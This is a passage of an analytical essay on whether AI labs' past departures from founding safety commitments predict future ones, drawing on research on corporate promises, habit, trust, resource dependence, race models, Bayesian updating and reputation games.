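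The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, made a much vaguer promise. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed its statement that companies should serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed signatory companies with 3,961 others, weighted to resemble them in size, profitability and other respects. In 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21 percentage points more likely to have a recorded violation of federal law. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones, and none of these gaps narrowed significantly after the signing.

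The results held when Raghunandan and Rajgopal matched companies on their number of employees instead of their market value, so company size is less likely to explain them, even though the signatories include some of the largest employers in the country. The violations were mostly minor, judging by the fines, and the researchers found no significant difference between signatories and other companies in major labour lawsuits or financial sanctions. They also cite earlier work showing that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing, which suggests few saw the statement as a change of strategy.

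Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They found that signatories had higher environmental and social ratings in 2019, and that signing predicted further improvement in their ratings for treatment of employees and communities. Signatories were also slightly more likely to stop doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing was informative because insincere chief executives were more likely to act against the statement later and face public shaming for it.

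The two pairs of researchers disagree more about what to measure than about the facts. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher ratings for signatories, but they argue that such ratings mainly reflect how much a company discloses. Violations seem a better measure of conduct, since a government agency records them and the company has less influence over the result. But they are narrow, and would miss a costly but lawful act such as leaving Russia. A forecaster who ignored the new promise and expected the existing gap in violations to continue would have been right.

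### Stable and changing circumstances

Psychologists often say that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour. *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) combined the results of 64 studies to test when this is true. In the 16 results that included both past and future behaviour, the correlation between them was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

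The results behind the average differed greatly between kinds of behaviour. Some studies covered things people do daily or weekly in much the same setting, such as wearing a seat belt or going to church. Others covered things people do at most a few times a year in less predictable settings, such as giving blood or getting a flu vaccination.

| | Frequent acts, stable setting | Rare acts, unstable setting |
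|---|---|---|
| Correlation of past with future behaviour | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Effect of past behaviour, with intentions held constant | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Effect of intentions, with past behaviour held constant | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that it accounts for. Past behaviour therefore accounted for about 35% of the variation in frequent acts in stable settings, but only 7% in rare acts in unstable ones. Ouellette and Wood attribute the difference to habit. People who repeat an act in a familiar setting come to do it with little thought. When the act is rare or the setting has changed, they have to make a decision, so their current intentions matter more.

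Frequent acts nearly always occurred in stable settings, so Ouellette and Wood merged frequency and stability into one measure and could not tell which made past behaviour predictive. Their work therefore doesn't quite establish that prediction fails when circumstances change, though people often cite it as showing this. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) later found, in *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits*, that intentions guided non-habitual behaviour whether or not the setting had changed, which suggests that rarity alone may be enough to make prediction fail.

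The two correlations in the table's first row also rest on only five studies each, the results varied a lot within each group, and the participants were mostly young adults. Follow-up averaged under three months, whereas labs' promises have to last for years. The psychologist Icek Ajzen objected that it explains little to say that someone arrives on time because they tend to be punctual. A record of past behaviour can help predict later behaviour without revealing why it occurs, but then nobody knows when the predictions will start to fail.

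Dropping a founding commitment is very unlike a habit, because a lab's leaders make such decisions rarely and deliberately, usually after the lab's costs or competitors have changed. If companies resemble individuals in this respect, the leaders' present intentions should predict their next decision better than their earlier decisions do. But outsiders can't measure those intentions nearly as well as researchers could measure people's intentions to get a flu vaccination. Those people had little to gain by misleading a researcher, while a lab's leaders can gain staff, customers and lighter regulation by overstating their commitment to safety.

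A lab's record should be more useful for predicting routine conduct, such as whether it publishes test results with each new model or lists all its changes when it revises a policy. These tasks recur in similar conditions and often fall to the same staff. Nobody has tested whether the findings on individual habits extend to AI labs, but testing this would be fairly easy as more models and policy revisions come out.

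### How people react to a broken promise

The studies above measure conduct, but people also form beliefs about AI labs, and those beliefs change in their own way. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) questioned the common assumption that trust is easy to break and hard to repair. In their laboratory study, people who had experienced untrustworthy behaviour could trust again once they saw a consistent series of trustworthy actions.

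Schweitzer and colleagues found that when deception accompanied the same untrustworthy behaviour, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a consistent series of trustworthy actions. A promise to change could speed up the recovery of trust considerably, but it was less effective after deception.

This may help explain the anger over Anthropic's pause commitment. Critics who believed employees had told them the policy was binding are likely to react more strongly than people who only saw a plan change.

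The experiment measured how much people trusted their partners, but not whether they were right to. Someone who remains wary of a former liar may be avoiding a real danger or missing a good opportunity. To find out which, researchers would have to let real partners act freely after a lie and check whether wary participants predicted the partners' behaviour better than trusting ones did. The result is therefore evidence about how a lab might lose or regain trust, not about how it will behave.

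Lies can also increase trust. In the four studies reported in *Prosocial Lies*, people were more willing to pass money to someone who had told a lie to help another person, even when they had only observed the lie. The money measured trust in the liar's good intentions, which is different from trust in what the liar says. A lab's supporters could confuse the two and assume that leaders who mean well will also keep their promises.

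Outside the laboratory, people may not react to a broken commitment because they may not notice it. Of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets, Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of the failure for only three, all of which had admitted it in their own reports. They detected no significant penalty for the 88 as a group in share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings. Yet companies had gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced the targets.

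Two of the three companies in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, had the failure in the headlines. Over roughly two weeks around the articles, their shares fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what the market would have predicted. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and other news may have moved the shares. But they illustrate an incentive to stay quiet, since companies that are honest about a missed promise may suffer more than those that stop mentioning it. Anthropic has admitted four lapses in following its own policy. Other labs may not have published theirs, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they had fewer.

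### Offences and lawful changes of policy

The adviser data are the best evidence here that a bad record predicts further misconduct. The main obstacle to applying them to the labs, as critics might reasonably want to, is that most of the labs' departures were lawful changes of policy. Such a change shows that a company no longer thought a rule worth keeping, not that it was willing to break one, as an offence does. The company may also have been right to make the change, as when it replaces an easy emissions target with a harder one.

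Repetition may also be harder to study in labs than in advisers. An adviser can commit the same offence the following year because the law remains in force, but a lab that deletes a promise can't delete it again. Researchers can look for repetition only in the lab's other promises, which may be too different to compare.

Penalties also differ, which may make revisions more likely to recur than offences. About half of the advisers lost or left their jobs after misconduct, and many of the others must have become more careful. A company that lawfully abandons a voluntary promise often faces no visible penalty, so it has less reason to behave differently next time.

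The adviser evidence therefore applies most directly to breaches of commitments that were still in force, such as xAI's missed deadline for its safety framework. But that evidence is about individuals, and the evidence about firms is weaker. Announced and silent revisions are more like the emissions targets that disappeared, and nobody has yet tested whether companies that drop one target are more likely to drop later ones. Now that the 2025 targets have expired, someone could test this by matching the companies in Jiang and colleagues' data to their later targets.

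## Why organisations leave their founding commitments

How well one dropped promise predicts the next depends on why the company dropped it. If its main investor insisted, the company may behave differently under another investor. If its chief executive never meant to keep the promise, a new chief executive might change the company's conduct, but a new investor will change little. Sociologists and management scholars debated such causes long before AI labs existed, and their explanations lead to different forecasts.

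### When a change counts as drift

Grimes, Williams and Zhao define mission drift in *Anchors Aweigh* as a perceived gap between what an organisation does and what outsiders regard as central and distinctive about it. Under this definition, the same change can make a company look inauthentic to one audience and responsive to another. When Disney released a PG-13 film under its family label in 2003, industry experts saw it as recognition that the film market had changed, whereas critics twenty years earlier had called another of its films too adult for Disney.

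They also distinguish departures that leaders coordinate from those that happen piecemeal. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was clearly coordinated. The chip shortage on OpenAI's Superalignment team may have been piecemeal, with managers refusing one request at a time, though outsiders don't know what the leaders had decided. Piecemeal departures can grow into large ones. Grimes and colleagues cite a study of a church whose small decisions built on one another until it had broken radically with its past.

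The paper presents a theory without testing it. Its definition of drift is also hard to use for forecasting, because it depends on how people perceive a company, which companies try to influence. According to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School, a company that responds well to a perceived drift should improve how people see its inconsistent actions. A lab could therefore seem to drift less by explaining itself better, but forecasters need to know whether its priorities have changed.

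### Dependence on funders

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out in full the best-known account of outside pressure, resource dependence theory. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces the theory's idea of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. A supplier has power over an organisation when it controls something the organisation values and can't get elsewhere. Managers want the organisation to survive and want to keep their own freedom of action, so they give way on what matters to the supplier, perhaps without ever being ordered to, and resist on the rest.

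Managers can reduce their dependence in several ways, which Davis and Cobb rank by how much freedom the organisation gives up. It gives up the least by finding a second supplier, more by forming an alliance, more again by giving the supplier board seats, and the most by merging. The labs chose different options. Anthropic took investment from both Amazon and Google, OpenAI tied itself closely to Microsoft, and DeepMind sold itself to Google. DeepMind's founders had the least power to enforce their conditions afterwards, as the theory would predict.

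A funder can also affect a commitment through a contract. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI's technology could count as AGI only after generating $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that such a threshold may reward both companies for delaying a declaration of AGI or staying vague about what the models can do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, and its promise to stop competing depends on that definition. The contract did not change the Charter, but it gave OpenAI a financial interest in how people use the term "AGI".

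OpenAI's removal of its profit cap fits the theory well, since investors had asked for ordinary shares. Google and Meta are harder to fit because they dropped military limits without needing outside capital. Dependence on the government's goodwill could explain their decisions, and Pfeffer and Salancik did use American defence contractors as a case study of government control. But anyone who looks for a powerful supplier after a departure will always find one, so a useful forecast has to name the supplier in advance.

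Having plenty of money doesn't necessarily protect a mission either. Grimes and colleagues expect that organisations that depend on others will change the core of their business to suit whoever controls the most resources. They expect well-funded organisations to change it too, because spare money encourages undisciplined experiments.

Davis and Cobb also identify a weakness in the theory's early evidence, which compared industries instead of companies. A pattern across groups may not hold for their individual members. In the 2008 US presidential election, well over 90% of African-American voters supported Barack Obama, yet states with larger African-American populations were slightly less likely to vote for him. Similarly, AI labs as a group needed more capital in the years when they weakened their promises, but this doesn't show that the labs that needed the most capital weakened their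 promises most.

If labs leave their commitments mainly because they depend on outside money, a lab's funding is a better guide to its future conduct than its past promises are. Departures should happen around the time of large investments or contracts, and should affect the promises that the new partner finds inconvenient.

### A race between labs

Competition can have the same effect even when no funder asks for anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a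 disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

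*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more, because skill then decides the race and skimping gains little.

With *μ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
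| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, the best team wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the same team with a lead of 1 would be completely safe. This link between lead and safety resembles Anthropic's current policy, under which the company promises to delay if it has a clear lead. The link also means that a lab's past caution is weak evidence of its future caution unless its lead is about the same.

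In the model, teams that would all prefer a safe race can end up in a dangerous one. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases, and the similar allowances in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies, are what one would expect from companies in that position.

The model is very simple, though, with a single winner and precautions that always slow a team down. Its teams also cannot make promises to one another, so it can't show how much a promise would slow the ratchet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also doubts that the labs are in this sort of dilemma, because he expects some competitors to welcome a rival's pause. If he is right, some labs would keep racing even if they were sure the others would stop, and a voluntary agreement would not hold.

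Karnofsky did not expect any leading lab to pause or slow significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to stop releasing new advanced models and OpenAI's delay of Astra may turn out to be exceptions, but neither company stopped developing AI altogether. The race between labs least explains why they drop limits on military use, since doing so does not make a model more capable, although it may bring in money to develop more capable ones.

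If competition is the main cause, we would expect labs to weaken the promises that slow them down, to do so when a rival is catching up, and to become more careful when they pull ahead.

### Leaders, allies and new staff

Other explanations start inside the organisation. Robert Michels, a German sociologist, wrote about Europe's socialist parties before the First World War. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary, "Who says organization says oligarchy". In *Oligarchy*, he argued that a class with political demands needs an organisation to pursue them, and that the organisation needs permanent leaders, who gain skills and information that the members lack. In his account, the leaders at first preserve the organisation to serve the cause, but gradually come to treat preserving it as the purpose.

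Safety-minded labs have an argument of the same form: they must build leading models to study and influence them, and this takes revenue, so protecting the business protects the mission. Karnofsky makes a version of it when he writes that Anthropic could not stay competitive if it treated business needs as almost worthless compared with risk reduction. He may well be right, but leaders could use the same argument to justify almost any departure from their commitments, so the argument alone can't show whether they still regard the company as a means to the mission.

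OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits Michels's account, since the chief executive returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. But Michels's "iron law" is too strong, because Amodei put Anthropic's business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The company also later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over who reviews its risk reports. If leaders mainly protect their own position, the first promises they drop would probably be the ones that let other people overrule them.

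The American sociologist Philip Selznick focused more on an organisation's allies. According to Davis and Cobb, the idea of co-optation comes from his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency. In co-optation, an organisation gives a powerful outsider a place in its governance in return for support, and loses some control over its goals. According to the sociologist Dobbin, Selznick's students also showed that managers often subvert official goals to pursue their own.

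Microsoft's brief time on OpenAI's board is weak evidence for co-optation. Microsoft took a non-voting seat after the 2023 crisis and gave it up in July 2024. OpenAI proposed ending non-profit control five months later, so it did not need Microsoft on its board to consider what investors wanted.

Growth can change an organisation even if its leaders and allies stay the same. Early recruits may have joined for the mission, while later ones may care more about the work or the pay. Shares give everyone a reason to protect the company's value. People who object strongly also tend to leave, as Leike and Turner did, so the next departure from a commitment may meet less resistance inside the company. Newcomers alone cannot explain the rewrite at Anthropic. Karnofsky joined full-time only in January 2025, but he had helped to develop the original idea, and the founders were still in charge.

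If labs leave their commitments because of internal change, a lab's record helps somewhat to predict its conduct, but the record goes out of date as the staff change. Resignations and the rules for selling shares may then be more informative than the wording of an old promise.

### Copying other labs

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) proposes three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike. Governments and other powerful bodies can push organisations towards the same practices. Organisations that are unsure what to do copy others. And people who share a profession carry its standards from one employer to the next.

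All three have affected AI labs. Uncertainty probably helped safety frameworks spread after Anthropic published the first one, because nobody knew how a company should manage such risks. Departures could spread in the same way, because once one respected lab has dropped a promise, its rivals can do so without standing out. Four labs loosened their military limits within about 13 months, and four weakened their pause pledges within about 18 months.

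Shared pressure would explain those dates equally well, since companies facing the same customer or competitor may act alike without copying each other. Borrowed wording, or a lab citing a rival's change as its reason, would be better evidence of imitation. The response to the Pentagon's demands in 2026 is some evidence against imitation, because other labs did not copy Anthropic's refusal, although Google's contract included similar limits in weaker language.

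When labs imitate one another, the first to depart from a founding commitment is especially important. If imitation is the main cause of departures, a prominent rival's latest change should predict a lab's next move better than the lab's own history does.

### Learning from a bad first attempt

Companies that rewrite their promises usually prefer a more flattering explanation. They say they made the promises when they knew little, found that parts did not work in practice, and replaced those parts. Karnofsky says that the rewrite of Anthropic's policy was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. He had always regarded the original as a first version. He thinks a promise works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Filters against biological weapons were such a target, but security against the best state-backed hackers was not.

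Karnofsky's essay also complicates this explanation. He writes that he already thought such security was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported asking for it anyway, expecting that companies would object to whatever they could not do, or that everyone would "figure something out" later. He did not expect people to treat the policy as a hard promise. So he already knew about part of the technical problem, and some of what he learned was about how people would interpret the policy.

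One critic who replied to him on LessWrong recalled repeatedly telling people that the higher security standard was unachievable, and advising them to assume that Anthropic would change it before having to meet it. The critic said that nearly every employee they spoke to dismissed this. If the recollection is accurate, an outsider correctly predicted Anthropic's most important departure by asking whether the standard could be met, without having to judge whether the company's leaders were honest.

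Departures should become rarer if companies learn to write better promises, but also if they learn to promise less. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the new goals are still demanding. Anthropic has said that it will try not to lower its safety goals merely because it "can't execute", so lowering them for that reason would be evidence against the learning explanation. Karnofsky expects a version 4.0 of the policy, which would not be evidence against that explanation if the changes made the policy more effective.

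### Leaders who never meant to be bound

Many critics think the leaders were never sincere. In their view, a leader makes a promise because it attracts staff and reassures regulators, keeps it while it is easy to keep, and drops it when it would start to restrict the organisation. Since the promise has already brought those benefits, the leader has every reason to make another.

Some evidence from the labs fits this. Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, which had advertised openness, Sutskever was privately content for it to stop sharing its science later. When Musk sued OpenAI over its change of structure, xAI was giving up, or had already given up, its own special status without announcing it. But secretly planning to change course later is different from having no principles, and Musk did keep his promise to release Grok's weights.

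People at the same company can also have different intentions for a policy. Karnofsky writes that, for him, a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. The critic who had warned about security had heard Anthropic employees describe the policy as binding. If both accounts are sincere, some people at Anthropic meant the policy to be binding while others saw it as a first draft.

Abandoning a very burdensome promise is poor evidence of bad faith. Karnofsky expects a company that made a commitment only for show to abandon it as soon as it clearly got in the way. But he thinks a sincere company should also drop a commitment to pause alone, because he considers such a pause a bad idea. The two companies would look the same. They should differ more over moderately burdensome promises, which a sincere company can keep and an insincere one would try to avoid. Anthropic's work on its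 biological weapons filters and OpenAI's treatment of requests for chips are therefore better evidence of character.

If leaders' character is the main cause, a lab's record helps predict its conduct while those leaders remain. The record should be much less useful for predicting the lab's conduct after they leave, but it should help predict how they will act at their next company.

### What lasts from the founding

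All these explanations concern change, but founding conditions can also persist. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that industries kept features of the period in which they began, long after the original reasons for them had gone. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik developed the idea in a 2013 review of research on imprinting. In imprinting, an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them after the surroundings change. Grimes and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which founders' early claims guide the first policies and routines, and later staff repeat those routines.

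OpenAI's non-profit still formally controls the business after more than ten years and several restructurings, and Anthropic habitually publishes numbered policies with an officer responsible for them. Both look like imprints, but neither protected every promise that came with it. A structure can last while people use it for something new, much as Zeiss's foundation outlived the conditions in which Abbe created it.

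The lasting influence of an organisation's founding may come from the freedom its founders kept to change course, rather than from their promises. OpenAI's founders reserved the right to change their structure when they created the capped-profit company in 2019, and its leaders have used that freedom since. Someone who studied only the founding ideals would expect more stability than someone who also studied how the founders qualified them.

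Imprinting theory is a reason to study the commitments labs kept as well as those they dropped. It predicts that routines from a lab's first years will outlast statements that never became part of daily work, and that those routines may survive a change of leaders.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | What to expect next | What a lab's own record adds | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
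| Dependence on funders | Departures on points that matter to a major funder or customer | Little, unless the lab still has the same funders | Labs with very different needs depart equally often |
| Competition | Weaker safety promises when rivals are close | Little, unless its lead is similar | Labs keep slow, costly safeguards in a close race |
| Internal change | Fewer limits on leaders, less resistance from staff | Some, until staff and incentives change | Leaders accept new limits that others can enforce |
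| Imitation | Departures soon after a prominent rival's | Little for followers | Labs ignore each other's changes |
| Learning | Fewer departures, from promises that are still demanding | Some, if the same people apply the lessons | The same kind of promise keeps failing |
| Character | Similar departures under the same leaders | A lot, and it follows the leaders | The same leaders keep moderately costly promises |
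| Founding imprint | Early routines and structures survive | A lot for routines, less for statements | New leaders quickly discard the routines |
| Each departure makes the next cheaper | Departures speed up | A lot, especially recent departures | Long gaps or reversals after a departure |

Labs share pressures from funders, competition and imitation. If these pressures fully explained departures, every lab exposed to them would eventually depart from its founding commitments, and knowing that a particular lab had done so before would add little to a prediction of its conduct. The loosening of military limits in 2024 and early 2025 seems to fit this explanation, but Anthropic's refusal in 2026 does not. Its leaders' character or the terms of the promise may explain the difference. Pressure can also determine which promise comes under strain, while leaders decide how long to resist and whether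 to tell anyone.

Changes of leadership offer a partial test. Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, so a clear change in how it treats its commitments would suggest that Hassabis's character had mattered. No change would be consistent with shared pressure, but also with the simpler explanation that Pichai makes the important decisions.

The last row of the table describes a possible effect of earlier departures, whatever first caused them. A company may find that its customers stayed, its angriest critics had already left and its staff now see revising commitments as normal, all of which make the next departure easier. Learning predicts the opposite, so the timing of departures ought to help distinguish the two explanations.

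The companies' records don't help much so far. By Zhu's count, a larger share of the changes weakened commitments in Anthropic's second large revision than in its first, which is not what one would expect if the company were steadily learning to write promises it could keep. But Anthropic adopted the principle of setting achievable goals only in that second revision, so a fair test starts with the goals it set in February 2026. OpenAI's departures don't show a steady acceleration either, because it withdrew its plan to end non-profit control after the attorneys general became involved.

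Counting revisions would also mislead, since a company may publish many small ones. The effort each revision takes would be a better measure. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He would like the next revision to meet somewhat less friction, though still some. If a similarly large loosening went through in a few weeks, that would suggest the first had made the second easier.

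## How much a track record should change an estimate

Nobody knows for certain why labs drop their commitments, so nobody can say exactly how much one dropped commitment should raise the estimate that the same lab will drop another. The answer can be worked out under different assumptions, but it varies widely between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is enough for the simple cases. The calculation gets harder when a lab's leaders know that people are watching their record, a situation that economists have modelled since the early 1980s.

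### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chances of two rival hypotheses. If a lab is three times as likely to be careful as careless, the odds that it is careful are 3 to 1. Dividing each number by their total, 4, gives the probabilities, 75% and 25%.

The rule itself, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* also derives in this form, is one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

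The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however shocking the evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A broken promise therefore counts against a lab only to the extent that a better lab would have been less likely to break it.

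### One departure, with numbers

Suppose there are two kinds of lab. When keeping a commitment would hurt its interests, a firm lab drops the commitment 30% of the time and an opportunistic lab drops it 80% of the time. An outsider who knows nothing else thinks a particular lab is equally likely to be either kind. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Before any evidence comes in, the chance that the lab will drop a commitment is halfway between 30% and 80%, or 55%. Then the lab drops one. The likelihood ratio is 80/30, so the odds of opportunism go from 1 to 1 to 8 to 3, which is a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. The chance of a second departure is now

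0.73 × 80% + 0.27 × 30% ≈ 66%.

If the lab had kept the commitment even though doing so put it at a disadvantage, the ratio would have been 20/70. The probability of opportunism would have fallen to 22%, and the chance of a departure next time to about 41%.

Now suppose pressure is so strong that even a firm lab drops a commitment that is hard to keep 75% of the time. The chance of a departure starts at 77.5% and rises to 77.6% after a first departure. The table gives more combinations, to one decimal place so that small changes are visible, though real forecasts would not justify that precision.

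| What the outsider has seen | Chance of a departure next time, if character matters (30% against 80%) | The same, if pressure dominates (75% against 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| One departure | 66.4% | 77.6% |
| Two departures | 73.8% | 77.7% |
| Three departures | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| One commitment kept | 41.1% | 77.2% |
| One kept and one dropped | 51.6% | 77.3% |

If character matters, the estimated chance that a lab will drop its next commitment reaches 77.5% only after three departures, whereas if pressure dominates, it is 77.5% even for a lab with no record. Two people can therefore agree that a lab will probably drop its next commitment but disagree about whether its past is the reason to think so. The disagreement matters to anyone choosing which lab to work for or buy from, because the labs' records are a useful guide only if character matters.

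### Departures that share a cause

The table counts each departure as independent evidence, but departures are often linked. OpenAI's plan to end non-profit control and its removal of the profit cap both followed from investors wanting ordinary shares. If a lab that drops one commitment is certain to drop a second, whichever kind of lab it is, the second departure adds no evidence. The estimate in the example should then stay at 66% instead of rising to 74%.

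A shared cause also makes one lab's departures evidence about other labs. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that character matters or that pressure dominates, which puts the estimate for any lab at about 66%. If four labs then drop the same sort of commitment, much as four labs loosened their limits on military use, the outsider should become about 80% confident that pressure dominates. The estimate for a fifth lab, which has not yet departed from a commitment, should rise to 73%. With these numbers, a first departure by the fifth lab itself would have raised its estimate by almost exactly the same amount.

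### Easy promises

Keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a lab is firm. Suppose that firm labs keep 98% of their easy promises and opportunistic labs keep 95%. If a lab keeps ten easy promises in a row, the estimated chance that it will drop a hard one falls only from 55% to 51%. If it instead keeps one hard promise, the estimate falls to 41%.

Breaking a promise that is easy to keep is quite different. The opportunistic lab does this 5% of the time and the firm one 2%. That ratio of 2.5 is nearly as large as the ratio for dropping a commitment that is hard to keep. xAI's missed deadline for its safety framework might therefore deserve more weight than its modest consequences suggest. But the calculation assumes that firm labs are also well organised, and a late document could equally result from a small and overworked policy staff.

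Breaking a promise that is almost impossible to keep is weak evidence about a lab. If 95% of firm labs and 99% of opportunistic ones would drop a commitment, seeing a lab drop it barely helps distinguish the two, but seeing a lab keep it would be strong evidence of firmness.

### Lists of failures

Suppose a lab has faced ten situations where keeping a founding commitment required a sacrifice, and a critic publishes a list of three departures. How much the list should change an estimate of the lab's future conduct depends on how the critic compiled it.

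If the three departures are the lab's whole record, each one multiplies the odds of opportunism by 8/3, and together they favour opportunism by 19 to 1. If the lab faced ten tests and the critic stopped looking after finding three departures, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1, because 62% of firm labs and practically all opportunistic labs would have departed at least three times. If the critic searched thoroughly and found that the lab had kept the other seven commitments, the evidence favours firmness by about 340 to 1, because an opportunistic lab would typically have dropped eight.

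The figure of 340 depends on treating the commitments as ten independent tests of similar difficulty, and real commitments don't fit that assumption. Including the seven missing cases changes even the direction of the evidence.

### Records go out of date

A record is evidence about the people and rules that produced it. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a lab changes so much that outsiders should treat it as a new one. One departure initially raises the estimate to 66%, but after five uneventful years it should fall to about 59%.

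A lab's circumstances can change faster than its character, so learning about its character may barely help an outsider predict its conduct. A lab that dropped a commitment when character affected the decision is 73% likely to be opportunistic. But if pressure dominates its next decision, the outsider should put the chance of another departure at 78.6%, compared with 77.5% for a lab with no record.

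### Time inconsistency

The labs in these examples have fixed chances of dropping a commitment. Real leaders decide whether to keep one, and an action that seemed right when they promised it can seem wrong when the time comes to do it, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described this problem in governments. In one example, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. If the government announced that it would never build flood defences there, and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the defences. Only a law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

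In Kydland and Prescott's notation, people make a decision *x*₁ in the first period, based partly on the policy *π*₂ that they expect in the second. A government planning ahead considers how *π*₂ will affect *x*₁. By the second period, people have already made that decision, so the government ignores the effect and prefers a different *π*₂, which makes the original plan time-inconsistent. This happens even though the government is honest, shares the public's goals, and considers the whole future at every step.

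A promise to pause development has much the same structure, because the lab gets most of the benefits, such as new recruits, long before it would have to pause. By then, mostly the drawbacks remain. A sincere lab might then drop the promise nearly as readily as a cynical one, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

When a lab faces its largest decision, its founders' sincerity therefore offers little protection. Whether somebody else can hold the lab to its commitments matters more, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware could with OpenAI's non-profit.

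The analogy is imperfect. The house-builders foresee what the government will do, whereas some people apparently took jobs at Anthropic, or changed their careers, because they believed its policy was binding. Labs also have to recruit and reassure people repeatedly, so some of the benefits of a promise are still to come. And the government in the example learns nothing new between the two periods. A lab that drops a safeguard because it has found that it doesn't work has a better reason than time inconsistency, although outsiders may struggle to tell which reason applies.

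### Keeping up appearances until the end

Models of reputation start from the need to be believed again. In the classic one, a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of many towns, one after another. If a competitor enters, the chain can fight a price war, which loses money, or share the market. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that fighting early would not scare off later competitors, though intuitively it should. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share. The competitor in the second-last town therefore knows that fighting there would achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

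Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restored the intuition by assuming that competitors see a small probability *p* that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight as if it enjoyed them, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it doesn't. With *n* towns to go, competitors stay out as long as *p* is greater than *b*ⁿ, where *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they gain from entering unopposed. If *b* is one half, a *p* of one in a thousand keeps them out until only about ten towns remain.

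In the AI version, a lab that keeps a promise against its short-term interests is like a chain that fights a price war, and a firm lab, which prefers to keep its promises, is like the chain that enjoys fighting. While many tests remain, both kinds of lab keep every promise. The likelihood ratio for a kept promise is therefore exactly 1, so a spotless record from this period should not change an estimate of which kind a lab is.

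The likelihood ratio rises above 1 only near the end of the game. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, *b* is one half and competitors initially think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys fighting. If a competitor enters with three towns to go, an ordinary chain fights with a probability of only one third. Fighting at that point therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the competitors' estimate from 10% to 25%.

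Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions independently in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982). In their version, competitors suspect that the company may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They stress that without some doubt of this kind, past behaviour would be irrelevant to forecasting, because everyone would already know what the company wanted. They also show that a reputation is worth more to a company, and that the company will pay more to build one, when it expects to use that reputation often and cares more about the future.

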